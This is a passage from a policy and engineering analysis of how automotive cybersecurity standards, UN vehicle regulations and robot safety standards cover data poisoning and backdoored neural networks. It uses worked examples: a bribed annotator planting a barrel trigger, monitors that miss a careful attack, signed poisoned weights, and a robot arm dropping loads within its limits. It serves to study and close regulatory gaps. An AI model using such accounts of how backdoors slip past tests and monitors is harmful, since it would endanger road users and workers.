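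The risk value also leaves out how likely the maker is to notice the attack. In the simulation by ud din and Ahmed, seven monitors watched the lane-keeping system. They raised an alarm on at most 2.4% of samples during the carefully designed attack, but the best monitor flagged about two thirds or more during four crude ones. All five attacks had a risk value of 5. The paper proposes a correction:

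*R* = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*

*I* and *F* are numbers for impact and feasibility, and *E* is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The careful attack scores 4.91, and an attack with random values scores 1.01. The simulated vehicle weighed only 380 kg and travelled at 20 km/h, so these scores are weak evidence about real cars. Including *E* still suits backdoors well, because a good backdoor produces normal results on clean test data. Under the present method, a crude poisoning attack that ruins performance on clean data gets the same risk value as a hidden backdoor if it causes the same harm and takes the same effort.

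### Do training data and weights count?

The weights are part of an item under ISO/SAE 21434, which defines an item as including all the electronics and software involved in a function such as lane keeping. A planted association between the barrel and a left turn fits the standard's definition of a weakness, a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and becomes a vulnerability once an attacker can exploit it.

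Training data is harder to classify under the standard. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) lists data as a possible asset, alongside systems, components and data communication. False labels can lead to a crash, so the labels contribute to value in the definition's sense. But the dataset never enters the car. The preview states that a team can consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but that these "are not in the scope of this document". The labelling platform and the training computers are such systems.

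A team can therefore include poisoned labels in its TARA as the cause of a threat to the weights, and should. The standard is less helpful for addressing that threat. According to the transcription, the team has to allocate cybersecurity requirements to the item or its components. A requirement that two people from different firms label each image doesn't belong to any component in the car, so the maker would have to put it in a contract or an internal procedure.

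ISO/SAE 21434 applies more directly outside the vehicle where it requires the maker to manage tools that can influence the cybersecurity of an item or component. Labelling software and training libraries are such tools. The maker might restrict who can change a label and keep a log of changes, which would help an investigator who found the odd barrels. These controls would not prevent an authorised annotator from writing false labels.

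ISO/SAE 21434's requirement for an incident response plan may not cover an attack that the maker discovers before release. The standard defines a cybersecurity incident as a "situation in the field" that can involve someone exploiting a vulnerability. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, note that if "in the field" means during operation, the term leaves out incidents during development. On that reading, poisoned labels that an auditor finds before release would not count as an incident, so the requirement would not apply. The maker would still have to deal with the weakness, but nothing in the definition prompts it to investigate the person who planted it.

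### Choosing and supervising suppliers

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a customer to evaluate whether a candidate supplier can develop its part, and maintain it afterward, in line with the standard. It recommends that suppliers provide a record of their cybersecurity capability. When the customer requests a price, it must include the cybersecurity goals or requirements for the part and a formal request to conform to the standard.

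The two companies then write a cybersecurity interface agreement that specifies contacts, the cybersecurity activities each side will carry out, the information they will share, milestones and the end of cybersecurity support. If one of them later identifies a vulnerability, they have to agree on what to do and who will do it.

These rules suit a company that sells a finished lane-keeping network better than they suit a labelling firm. The preview defines a customer as someone who receives a service or product, so a maker that buys labels is a customer. But the agreement divides "cybersecurity activities", and drawing lane markings on photographs isn't one, so a maker could conclude that it has nothing to divide with the labelling firm. Even if the maker evaluates the firm, it would check the firm's ability to follow a standard for vehicle electronics, not its ability to notice a bribed employee.

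A template agreement from the German car industry association (VDA) shows which responsibilities companies usually divide. Under VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), the car maker is responsible for the TARA, and the supplier checks the result against a generic TARA of its own part. For clauses 5 to 9 of the standard, the template lists documents such as the cybersecurity plan, the TARA and the cybersecurity goals, but it has no entry for training data or models. A car maker could easily add a row for who may edit labels and who checks them.

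Grimm and colleagues report, from work with at least seven automotive companies, that customers and suppliers usually exchange only the bare minimum of information. The researchers also knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results. This makes a poisoning attack especially hard to score, because the labelling firm knows how many people can alter a label, while the maker knows what a wrong label could do on the road. If they don't share this, the maker has to guess at the window of opportunity and the labelling firm has to guess at the impact.

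Grimm and colleagues also found that the standard is not explicit about how to update a TARA. The attacker's opportunities change whenever the maker hires a new contractor or retrains on images from customers' cars, so a rating from the concept phase could be out of date before the first car is sold.

### Reused, bought-in and downloaded models

Many makers don't train a network from scratch, and different rules apply depending on where they get it. The table follows the transcription.

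| Kind of component | Example | The maker's duty | Effect on a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | Last year's network, fine-tuned on new images | Identify what has changed and how this affects earlier assumptions and claims | Helps if the maker treats the new data as a change |
| Out-of-context (not developed for a specific item) | A lane detector that a supplier sells to several makers | Validate the supplier's documented claims and assumptions | Helps only if the supplier made a claim about its data |
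| Off-the-shelf | A public backbone | Check that the documentation is sufficient, and do the missing cybersecurity work if it isn't | Exposes missing evidence, not the trigger itself |

The preview does not define "off-the-shelf". Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, a handbook chapter for practitioners, describes such a component as one developed for many uses without considering the buyer's exact product. A public backbone fits that description well. The chapter also warns that whoever integrates a component takes on its cybersecurity risks.

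The standard's rule on off-the-shelf components may be its most useful one for a downloaded backbone. The maker has to gather the cybersecurity documentation and decide whether it is sufficient. A typical public model comes with accuracy figures and perhaps a description of its training data, which are unlikely to satisfy a careful reviewer. If the documentation is insufficient, the maker has to identify and carry out the activities needed to conform to the standard, not just record the gap.

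Under the rule for reused components, fine-tuning counts as a modification and calls for a new analysis. That analysis should cover whether claims about the old weights still hold. But the maker may regard fine-tuning as routine maintenance, in which case the analysis may be a formality.

### Verification methods written for ordinary software

If the TARA works as intended and the team sets a requirement that the network must not contain a planted trigger, the team then has to verify that requirement. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), a presentation on guidance that extends the standard's example verification methods, lists those methods. They include requirements-based and interface tests, control-flow and data-flow checks, static and dynamic analysis, fuzz testing, mutation testing and penetration testing.

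Most of these methods look for faults in code, and a backdoored network can run on code without faults. Control-flow analysis follows the branches a program can take, but the network performs essentially the same multiplications whether or not a barrel is in view. Static analysis would examine the program that runs the network and find nothing wrong. Fuzz testing feeds in many random or malformed inputs and usually looks for crashes. Those inputs are unlikely to contain the barrel, and even if one did, the poisoned network would output a valid steering angle instead of crashing.

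The methods for choosing test cases have the same limitation. Testers can divide inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, such as dry daytime bends, and test a few from each. The barrel image falls into one of those classes, but testers have no reason to pick it. They can also test values at the edge of the permitted range or guess likely errors. A tester who has read about the attack by Han and colleagues might think to test traffic cones, but not every object an attacker could choose.

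The team also has to measure how much its tests cover. For ordinary software, a common measure is the share of program lines the tests run. But testing the network on a single photograph of an empty road could run nearly every line of its code.

Two of the methods, penetration testing and mutation testing, could help if a team adapted them. The preview defines penetration testing as testing that mimics real-world attacks. A tester could pose as a dishonest annotator, insert a few hundred false labels with a harmless trigger and see whether the quality checks catch them. In mutation testing, developers introduce small faults into software to see whether their tests detect them. For a learned component, they could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network and run the usual tests on it. Either method would show how well the maker's checks detect a known attack, but would not prove that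 the real network is clean.

The standard also recommends testing for unidentified weaknesses, but a team may skip this if it gives a reason. A team could easily claim that no accepted method exists for neural networks, so it matters how well backdoor-detection tools work.

### Assurance levels and the second edition

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, one of three relevant ISO and SAE projects, expands on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which determine how thoroughly a team works and appear in an annex of the 2021 standard. In the annex's example, the level depends on the impact and the attack vector. An attack through physical access gets CAL2 if its impact is severe and CAL1 if it is major.

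In an example from the draft that Wooderson describes in May 2025, the CAL determines what a cybersecurity assessment contains and how independent the person who reviews the decision to hold one must be. Wooderson proposes extending this to the assessor, with no assessment required at CAL1, an assessor from outside the team at CAL2 and one from outside the department at CAL3. Under that proposal, a team that counts the barrel as physical access and rates the impact as major would not need an assessment.

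The same document introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating a maker wants an attack to have once security measures are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it to appear in an informative annex and to help customers and suppliers communicate. A maker could set such a target in a labelling contract. The bribed-annotator attack scores 11 points, and low feasibility starts at 20, so a target of "low" requires measures that add at least 9 points. Suppose the contractor randomly assigns each image to two annotators in different offices, so that one person can no longer decide a label. If this changes the window of opportunity from easy to difficult, it adds 9 points, and the risk value falls from 5 to 3.

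This is only as reliable as the claim that the measure works. Breier and Hou give a protective measure in hardware no credit until there is evidence of its strength, and the same rule would suit labelling. The contractor could provide such evidence by letting the maker insert false labels and reporting how many the second annotator caught.

ISO/SAE TR 8477 is a technical report on verification and validation, so it contains guidance and no requirements. Wooderson describes its scope as "objective-oriented, not solution-oriented", which suggests that it explains what tests should achieve more than how to test a particular technology. BSI's page for the British committee, *AUE/32/1*, lists the report's publication date as 25 November 2026 and PAS 8475 as still in the approval stage.

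The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further off. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The group had decided to keep the scope and structure. The new edition will still exclude external systems and refer to other standards for them. The group plans to merge TR 8477 into the text and add more guidance on out-of-context components and on how suppliers conduct a TARA.

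Wooderson's two presentations and Krzeszewski's do not mention AI, though the finished documents may include more. A decision to keep external systems out of scope matters for poisoning either way, because it leaves the labelling platform and the training computers to other standards.

### Leaving out technologies on purpose

ISO/SAE 21434's omission of poisoning can be defended. According to its scope statement, the document "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions", and it aims to let engineering keep up with new technology and evolving attack methods. A list of attacks from 2021 would already look old, and some teams would treat it as complete. By this argument, a team that analyses its assets properly will trace a damage scenario to the weights, and from the weights to the people who label the data, even though the standard doesn't mention poisoning.

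This defends the main requirements well, and the worked example supports it, since the TARA handled both attacks with the existing definitions. It doesn't answer the other two problems. The scope ends at the edge of the vehicle, so it would exclude the labelling platform however general the wording was. The lists of example verification methods already name particular techniques, nearly all suited to conventional software and hardware, so adding one for learned components would not make the standard less neutral.

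Krzeszewski's plan for the second edition includes at least two worked examples of a TARA, and one of them could cover a network trained on images from an outside labelling firm.

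## What does UN Regulation 155 oblige vehicle makers to show about their models and suppliers?

UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to show that it has looked for cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and dealt with the ones it found. This covers poisoned models in principle, because the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" besides the threats the regulation lists. But the regulation doesn't mention machine learning or training data, and it gives approval authorities no criteria for judging how well a maker protects its data, so two makers with very different controls over their labelling contractors could both get approval.

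*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) includes amendments up to Supplement 3, which took effect in January 2025. The regulation applies to road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, from motorcycles to lorries and trailers.

### The certificate and the type approval

A vehicle maker needs two decisions from an approval authority, one about the company and one about the vehicle. The authority may leave the checks to a designated testing organisation called a technical service. The Italian Type Approval Authority's (2022) published procedures include separate report templates for auditing the maker's management system and for assessing and testing the vehicle.

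A vehicle maker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS). To get it, the maker must show that it has processes for finding, assessing and treating risks, for testing, and for detecting attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production until the last vehicle goes out of use. The maker must also sign a declaration that it will maintain them.

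The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time whether the maker still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. The maker must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance. If a maker gets its certificate in January and hires a cheaper labelling contractor in March, the authority's chance of hearing about it before the next audit depends largely on whether the maker thinks labelling is relevant to cybersecurity.

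The second decision is the type approval of the vehicle. The maker needs a valid certificate, a risk assessment for that vehicle type, protective measures and tests of those measures. An exception covers cars, lorries and trailers first approved before July 2024, and later extensions of those approvals. If the maker can show that it could not have developed the vehicle under a certified system, it only has to show that it "adequately considered" cybersecurity during development. A network trained for such a car may never have been subject to the full supplier rules.

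The two decisions can also come from different authorities. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online register that summarises papers submitted to the UN's vehicle working groups, describes a case reported by Germany in which this split caused problems with assessment and enforcement. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK have proposed requiring the same authority for both. The change would matter for poisoning because the authority that audited how the maker handles suppliers would also see the vehicle that contains the supplier's model.

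### Labelling firms and downloaded models

To get the certificate, the maker must show how it manages dependencies on "contracted suppliers, service providers or manufacturer's sub-organizations" (paragraph 7.2.2.5). It must also identify and manage supplier-related risks for the vehicle itself (paragraph 7.3.2). The authority then checks documents to see whether the maker has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain (paragraph 5.1.1).

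Because Regulation 155 mentions service providers, a maker has a weaker case for leaving out a labelling firm, which provides a service the maker depends on for correct labels. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the maker could argue that the firm does no cybersecurity work and so needs no interface agreement. In the barrel example, an auditor could fairly ask how the maker would notice an annotator who had taken a bribe.

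Paragraph 7.2.2.5 may not cover a public backbone, because the maker has no contract with whoever uploaded it. Paragraph 7.3.2 isn't limited to contracted suppliers, so an authority could treat the uploader as a supplier. Either way, the backbone becomes part of the vehicle, so it falls within the risk assessment.

The approval authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity, so a supplier that won't disclose how it trained a model could prevent approval. The maker or supplier must provide enough information for the checks even if it is a trade secret, and the authority treats it as confidential. But the authority will probably ask about data sources only if it already considers them relevant.

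These are still checks of documents. A labelling firm with one dishonest annotator can truthfully describe its staff vetting and access controls, and the annotator's edits will look like ordinary work in the log. The form that accompanies an application has a single line for the supply chain, a "description of the consideration of the supply chain with respect to cyber security", which a maker could fill in without mentioning training data.

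Documents may be more useful after an attack. For at least ten years after production ends, the maker must keep any material it opened for inspection. If that material includes a record of who labelled which images, an investigator could consult it long after the first crash. The regulation does not require the maker to produce such a record.

### The closest threats in Annex 5

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type, which makers usually base on a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The assessment must cover the vehicle's elements, their interactions with each other and with external systems, all the threats in Part A of Annex 5, and any other relevant risks.

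The regulation's definitions of threat and vulnerability are broad enough to cover poisoning. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and a vulnerability is a weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit. The bribed annotator is therefore a threat, and the learned link between the barrel and a left turn is a vulnerability. The regulation extends further beyond the car than ISO/SAE 21434 does, because Part C of Annex 5 contains measures for areas outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers.

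Four of the listed threats come closest to poisoning. Annex 5 links each to one or more mitigations, which have numbers such as M1.

| Entry | Threat | Mitigation | Fit with a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Staff abuse their privileges on a back-end server | M1: security controls to minimise insider attacks | Good, if the labelling platform counts as a back-end server |
| 12.3 | Someone manipulates software before an intact update process | M16: secure update procedures | Good for the threat, poor for the mitigation |
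| 27.1 | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | M23: best practices for development | Close, especially for a supplied model |
| 28.1 | Software bugs | M23, plus testing with adequate coverage | Poor: the code may have no bug |

Entry 1.1 describes what the annotator does, and M1 suggests suitable remedies, such as requiring two people to agree on each label. But the entry is under a heading about servers "related to vehicles in the field". That heading plausibly covers a platform that labels images from customers' cars, but it may not cover one that labels the maker's own test drives years before the first sale, even though the annotator's act and its effect on the road are the same in both cases.

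Entry 12.3 covers software that is already corrupt when a sound update process begins. This is very close to the case of a maker sending out a poisoned network over the air. M16 calls for secure update procedures, but these are already in place in this case, and securing them further won't remove the backdoor.

Paragraph 7.3.4 partly makes up for such mismatches. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the maker must ensure that another appropriate one is implemented. A maker that understands the attack therefore can't rely on M16 alone. But the paragraph covers risks identified in the maker's own assessment, so it doesn't require a maker to mitigate poisoned labels if its team never considered them.

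Entry 27.1 is listed under the heading that parts or supplies "could be compromised to permit vehicles to be attacked". A backbone with a planted trigger is software engineered to enable an attack, so a backdoor probably fits best under this entry in Annex 5. Entry 28.1 is mainly about known bad code, which testers can search for. It asks for tests with adequate coverage, but a test can run nearly every line of the network's code without including the trigger barrel.

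The annex is less helpful on the trigger. It lists interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The barrel does neither, because the camera records it accurately. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help against a trigger that only one type of sensor can detect.

### What "best practices" leaves open

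For entry 27.1, the whole mitigation is the main sentence of M23: "Cybersecurity best practices for software and hardware development shall be followed". Several other mitigations point to examples, such as guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, but M23 does not. The regulation requires makers to use cryptographic modules that conform to consensus standards or to justify any departure, but it has no equivalent requirement for training a model.

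Engineers and authorities therefore have to decide what the duty requires, which has the advantage that the duty can grow with the field. In 2021, few people would have expected a car maker to test its labelling contractor with deliberately false labels. Given the attacks researchers have published since, an authority could reasonably argue that a careful maker would run a similar test.

But M23 doesn't specify how much a maker must do. Suppose one maker reviews its training code, scans its software libraries for known vulnerabilities and restricts access to its training computers. Another does all this, records the source of every image and has a second firm relabel a sample. Both can claim to follow best practices. If the authority uses ISO/SAE 21434 as its benchmark, the first maker would probably pass, because the standard excludes external systems and its example test methods mostly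 suit conventional software. The authority would need some other basis for requiring the second maker's additional controls as best practice.

### A signed but poisoned model

In the barrel case, the maker trains the lane-keeping network on the poisoned dataset, tests it, signs the weights and fits the car with software that checks the signature. The maker's risk assessment lists tampering with the weights as a threat and the signature as the countermeasure.

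Under paragraph 5.1.2, the authority tests a vehicle to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. If one of those measures is a signature check on model weights, testers might confirm that the car rejects altered weights and accepts the maker's own. The car could pass this test even if the maker's own weights contain a backdoor that makes it swerve at a barrel.

The authority tests by sampling, focusing on the risks that the assessment rates high. Suppose the assessment lists 40 risks, eight of them high, and the authority checks all eight and two of the other 32 at random. It will certainly check the risk of false labels if the maker rated that risk high, and otherwise the chance is 2 in 32, or about 6%. The rating can depend on whether an analyst counts the months of waiting as part of the attack, as the scoring of the bribed annotator showed.

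A test on the car can't show whether a second annotator catches false labels, even if the sample includes some. That evidence has to come from the documents or from the audit of the management system. The maker must also do "appropriate and sufficient" testing of its security measures before approval. If it relies on a second annotator, that testing could include a trial with planted false labels. The authority must refuse approval if the maker hasn't tested its measures properly, so the testing requirement is probably the regulation's most useful provision against poisoning. It works only if the maker names the labelling check as a security measure.

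### Updates that change only the weights

Regulation 156 covers software updates and the vehicle maker's system for managing them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from VCA, the UK's approval authority. VCA names ISO 24089, *Road Vehicles – Software Update Engineering*, as the closest standard.

Regulation 156 counts digital data as software along with instructions, so new weights are an update even if no code has changed. The maker has to protect the update from tampering and work out whether it affects any approved system. ISO 24089, as its title suggests, covers how the update is engineered, not how the network inside it is trained. Neither document gives a maker much reason to re-examine the training labels.

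Suppose the maker retrains an unpoisoned lane-keeping network on a larger dataset that now includes the 500 barrel images. Its performance on clean inputs barely changes, and the speed range and steering limits stay the same. The maker reasonably but wrongly concludes from this evidence that the update leaves the approved function unchanged.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body responsible for these regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a WP.29 paper recommends that software updates from AI functionality should not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. This is sensible for a network that learns to drive faster or to work at night, but it doesn't help much with a backdoor, because the attacker has tried to leave every measured function unchanged.

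Paragraph 8.1 of Regulation 155 requires the maker to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documentation the regulation requires. If the maker updates a network with images from a new contractor, the description of the supply chain may be out of date even though the network performs as before. On a strict reading, the maker would have to report the update for that reason. The authority could then accept it under the existing approval or ask for a further assessment.

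A wider proposal would add software identification numbers to 13 UN regulations, including those on steering and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), it would also require makers to tell technical services about the hardware and software that influence performance. The identification number could help an investigator establish which software version a car was running when it swerved, but it wouldn't show who had labelled the training images.

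### Yearly reports

After approval, paragraph 7.4 requires the maker to report its monitoring results, including any new cyberattacks, at least once a year, or more often if relevant. The maker must also confirm that its mitigations are still effective. If the report or the maker's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

If nobody has used the backdoor, the maker can truthfully report that no one has broken the signature and that it has seen no attacks. Once someone places the first barrel, the maker has to recognise the swerve as a possible attack. The regulation requires logs that help to detect attacks and allow forensic analysis, but it doesn't specify what to record. A log of network messages and failed logins would be useful after a conventional attack, but it would not include the camera images from the seconds before the swerve.

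### Is the catch-all clause enough?

Some engineers and lawyers would say that the regulation already does what it needs to. It requires an exhaustive assessment of relevant risks, and a maker that ignored poisoning after several published attacks on lane detectors would struggle to call its assessment exhaustive. The maker must then provide a mitigation that works, whether or not Annex 5 lists one. An authority can refuse approval if the assessment or the mitigation is missing. The argument against listing specific attacks in ISO/SAE 21434 also applies to the regulation.

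The opposing argument is that authorities don't know how to apply the clause to learned components. In a proposal to WP.29 in March 2025, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), the UK and Germany said that makers were presenting vehicles that used AI in safety-critical functions while approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". A year later, Sweden's representative told WP.29 that it would eventually need to clarify how authorities should assess the use of AI. Regulation 155 requires authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It cites ISO 26262, the provisional version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples, but none of these is a guide to auditing a training dataset.

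These statements concern AI in general, and none of the three governments claimed that Regulation 155 fails on poisoning. They still matter because they come from governments whose authorities grant approvals. The first argument is right about what the regulation allows an authority to demand. But an authority might not demand it, because an official who refuses approval has to explain which control was missing and why the maker should have had it.

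Approval authorities can develop such criteria without amending the regulation. Each authority must share its assessment methods and minimum performance levels with the others through a secure database, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. The others can comment. If they can't resolve a disagreement, WP.29's working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) has to agree on a common interpretation, which all authorities must then follow. A single authority could start this process by adding a question about the origin and labelling of training data to its audit.

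GRVA could also revise its interpretation document for Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA discussed the document before the regulation took effect because cybersecurity was "a rather new matter" for some of those involved. But the recent proposals in GlobalAutoRegs' summaries to May 2026 concern certificates, converted vehicles, approval of individual components and risks from fleet operators. A formal proposal of July 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), also covers converted vehicles. None of these summaries mentions learned components.

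GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025) summarises a UK proposal from September 2025 to close two gaps in the regulation, one in software development and the other in vehicles overseen by a fleet operator. The UK's more detailed version of April 2026 dealt with operators. The UK has also proposed letting suppliers obtain approval for components. The authority would then directly scrutinise a company that sells a complete lane-keeping unit, but not the firm that labels data for that company.

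### The UN group on AI

In response to the UK and German proposal, WP.29 set up an informal group on AI, which is writing a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. The group's April 2026 catalogue of 23 risks includes data poisoning and links each risk to frameworks such as ISO/PAS 8800 and NIST's AI risk management framework (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the same month, the UK proposed adding inadequate management of AI supply-chain risks. The consolidated draft of May 2026 lists data poisoning under data management.

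The document will illustrate practices rather than set requirements, at least at first. Germany and Japan wanted it to include recommended requirements, including some for datasets. The AAPC, an American car industry group, wanted neutral statements that would not pre-empt regulation. When WP.29 created the group, the EU insisted that the group's work should not prejudge any later decision to draft binding rules.

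GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the version that went to WP.29 in June 2026, which draws its risk practices partly from Regulations 155 and 156. Those regulations leave the content open, so an authority looking up how to handle poisoning could be referred back to the regulation it started with. WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives June 2027 as the date for a formal document. A separate draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats data as "a safety-relevant engineering artefact", meaning engineers should manage it as carefully as a vehicle part. If the final version keeps this idea, an auditor could cite it when asking who labelled the images.

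In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a more practical step, in which makers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover the data life cycle, model development, change control and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Authorities would therefore audit labelling explicitly, whereas Regulation 155 covers it only by implication. The Netherlands also presents the system as a way to avoid AI test procedures for each product and re-approval of model updates. That would save makers a great deal of work, but the safety of each update would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the audit.

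### The regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted two texts on self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation (GTR 26). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force six months later unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object.

According to Japan's account to WP.29, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, these texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes the January draft's main standard, which is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". A car that swerves at a barrel fails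 that standard, whoever caused the fault. An authority would still need evidence of the fault, and a safety case built on clean test drives won't provide that evidence.

The global text includes cyber and software requirements, which the UN group responsible for Regulation 155 reviewed in April 2026. The summary of the text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers safety management, the safety case, monitoring, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, but doesn't mention training data.

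Work on a second phase has begun. In October 2026, Japan proposed reviewing how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task from perception to decision. Japan noted that it is hard to understand how such a model decides, reproduce its behaviour, and find root causes after an accident. These problems would also make a backdoor harder to find. Japan suggested identifying the issues first, then considering requirements specific to these systems and amending the rules if necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final drafts for this phase are due by January 2029.

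### China's GB 44495

China's mandatory national standard on vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle's external connections, communications, software updates and data. These more detailed tests leave makers less room to argue about what is enough. However, they apply to the finished vehicle, so a poisoned network with a valid signature would probably pass them too. Only the management system requirement might cover the labelling contractor.

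## How do robot safety standards treat a compromised learned policy?

Robot safety standards do little to check the learned policy. Engineers assume the task software may fail and add simpler safety functions that slow or stop the robot. These functions protect against a backdoor as well as a bug, but only if the danger involves something they measure, such as speed or the distance to a person. A robot could still drop a heavy part on someone's hand while staying within those limits.

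ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical equipment, sell most of the relevant standards. The public evidence on ISO 10218 consists of scope statements, a list of changes and comments by engineers who work with it. The EU's Machinery Regulation is free to read, and so is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that India has adopted word for word.

### Safety functions around the policy

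A robot maker starts with a risk assessment, usually under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, describes much the same process. The maker defines the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. It must remove hazards by design where it can, protect people from the rest, and warn users about any remaining risk.

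Suppose a workshop has a robot arm that passes parts and tools to a mechanic. The maker might choose a light arm with rounded edges, which is a design measure, and then add safety functions. A protective stop halts the arm when someone enters a zone. Other safety functions limit the arm's speed, the force it exerts on a person, or how close a person can get while it moves. The last of these needs a minimum distance:

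minimum distance = walking speed × time until the arm stops + distance the arm travels in that time

For a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 0.25 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in another 0.3, the required separation is about 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 metres, where the first term is the distance the person walks before the arm stops and the second is the distance the arm moves. Real calculations add margins for factors such as sensor error.

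Designers usually run these functions on a safety controller that is separate from the computer running the policy, has its own inputs and can cut power to the motors. If a backdoored policy commands 2 m/s, the safety controller stops the arm whatever the cause, like the steering limiter in a car. Robot makers also have an advantage over car makers, because an arm fixed to a bench is usually safe once it stops, unlike a car on a motorway.

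ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 provide two ways to grade the reliability of a safety function. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, the new ISO 10218 sets a minimum of either performance level d with a Category 3 design or one of two versions of safety integrity level 2. Category 3 roughly means that no single fault can disable the safety function. One version of safety integrity level 2 allows fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or fewer than one in about 258 years of continuous operation.

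That figure covers only the safety function, but a backdoor can make its failures matter more. At that rate, ten thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would have about nine dangerous failures a year. Most would do no harm, because a policy without a backdoor rarely exceeds the speed limit and maintenance should find the fault. A backdoored policy that kept commanding excessive speed would be much more likely to exceed the limit while the monitor was broken.

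### What a backdoored policy can do within the limits

Suppose the workshop arm carries up to 5 kg, moves at no more than 0.25 m/s and stops if it presses on anything with more than 100 newtons of force. These numbers are illustrative. The arm's policy came from a supplier and contains a backdoor triggered by a red mug on the bench, one of the triggers in the *BadVLA* experiments.

With the mug in view, the arm lifts a 5 kg part 1.2 metres above the floor, moves it over the mechanic's foot and opens the gripper. The arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s, so the part's kinetic energy while carried is at most ½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 joules. When the part lands, it has 5 × 9.81 × 1.2 ≈ 59 joules, more than 350 times as much. The speed monitor doesn't detect this because it measures the arm, which stays within its limit.

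The force limit has a similar gap. If the robot's housing presses on a person with 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre, which is uncomfortable at worst. If the robot is holding a pointed tool and the same force acts on one square millimetre, the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. The robot would stop at the same force in both cases, but in the second the tool would already have pierced the mechanic's arm.

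Keeping people at a distance works much better. A part released at 0.25 m/s from a height of 1.2 metres lands about 12 centimetres further on, well short of someone 0.7 metres away. A fence protects people even better, since what a light, slow arm does behind it makes almost no difference to their safety. But this arm hands things to a mechanic, so during handover the maker can't use separation and has to rely on limiting speed and force.

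Some of the harm a compromised robot causes can happen later, when nobody is near it. A backdoored arm could tighten a car's wheel bolts to half the correct torque. No protective stop would prevent that, so someone would have to check the bolts.

These are guesses about what an attacker might choose, but the real-arm trials in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* make a specific harmful movement plausible.

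A careful risk assessment would list dropped loads anyway, but its estimate of how likely they are may be wrong. If the policy drops one part in 10,000 during ordinary trials, the maker may reasonably settle for a gripper that stays closed when the power fails and a warning to wear safety shoes. If a compromised policy then commands the gripper to open, the shoes would protect the mechanic's toes, but the gripper's design wouldn't help because the power is still on.

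The maker could add a safety function for this hazard, such as a rule in the safety controller that the gripper opens only within 10 centimetres of the bench. A part that fell that far would land with about 5 joules. This would work well for a robot with one known task. A general-purpose robot that pours, cuts, throws and carries would need a different rule for each task, and a single rule strict enough to cover them all might prevent it from doing anything useful. The Indian edition of TR 5469, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns of this problem with simple output limits, which can make a learned component do little more than imitate the limiter.

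### Cybersecurity in the 2025 editions of ISO 10218

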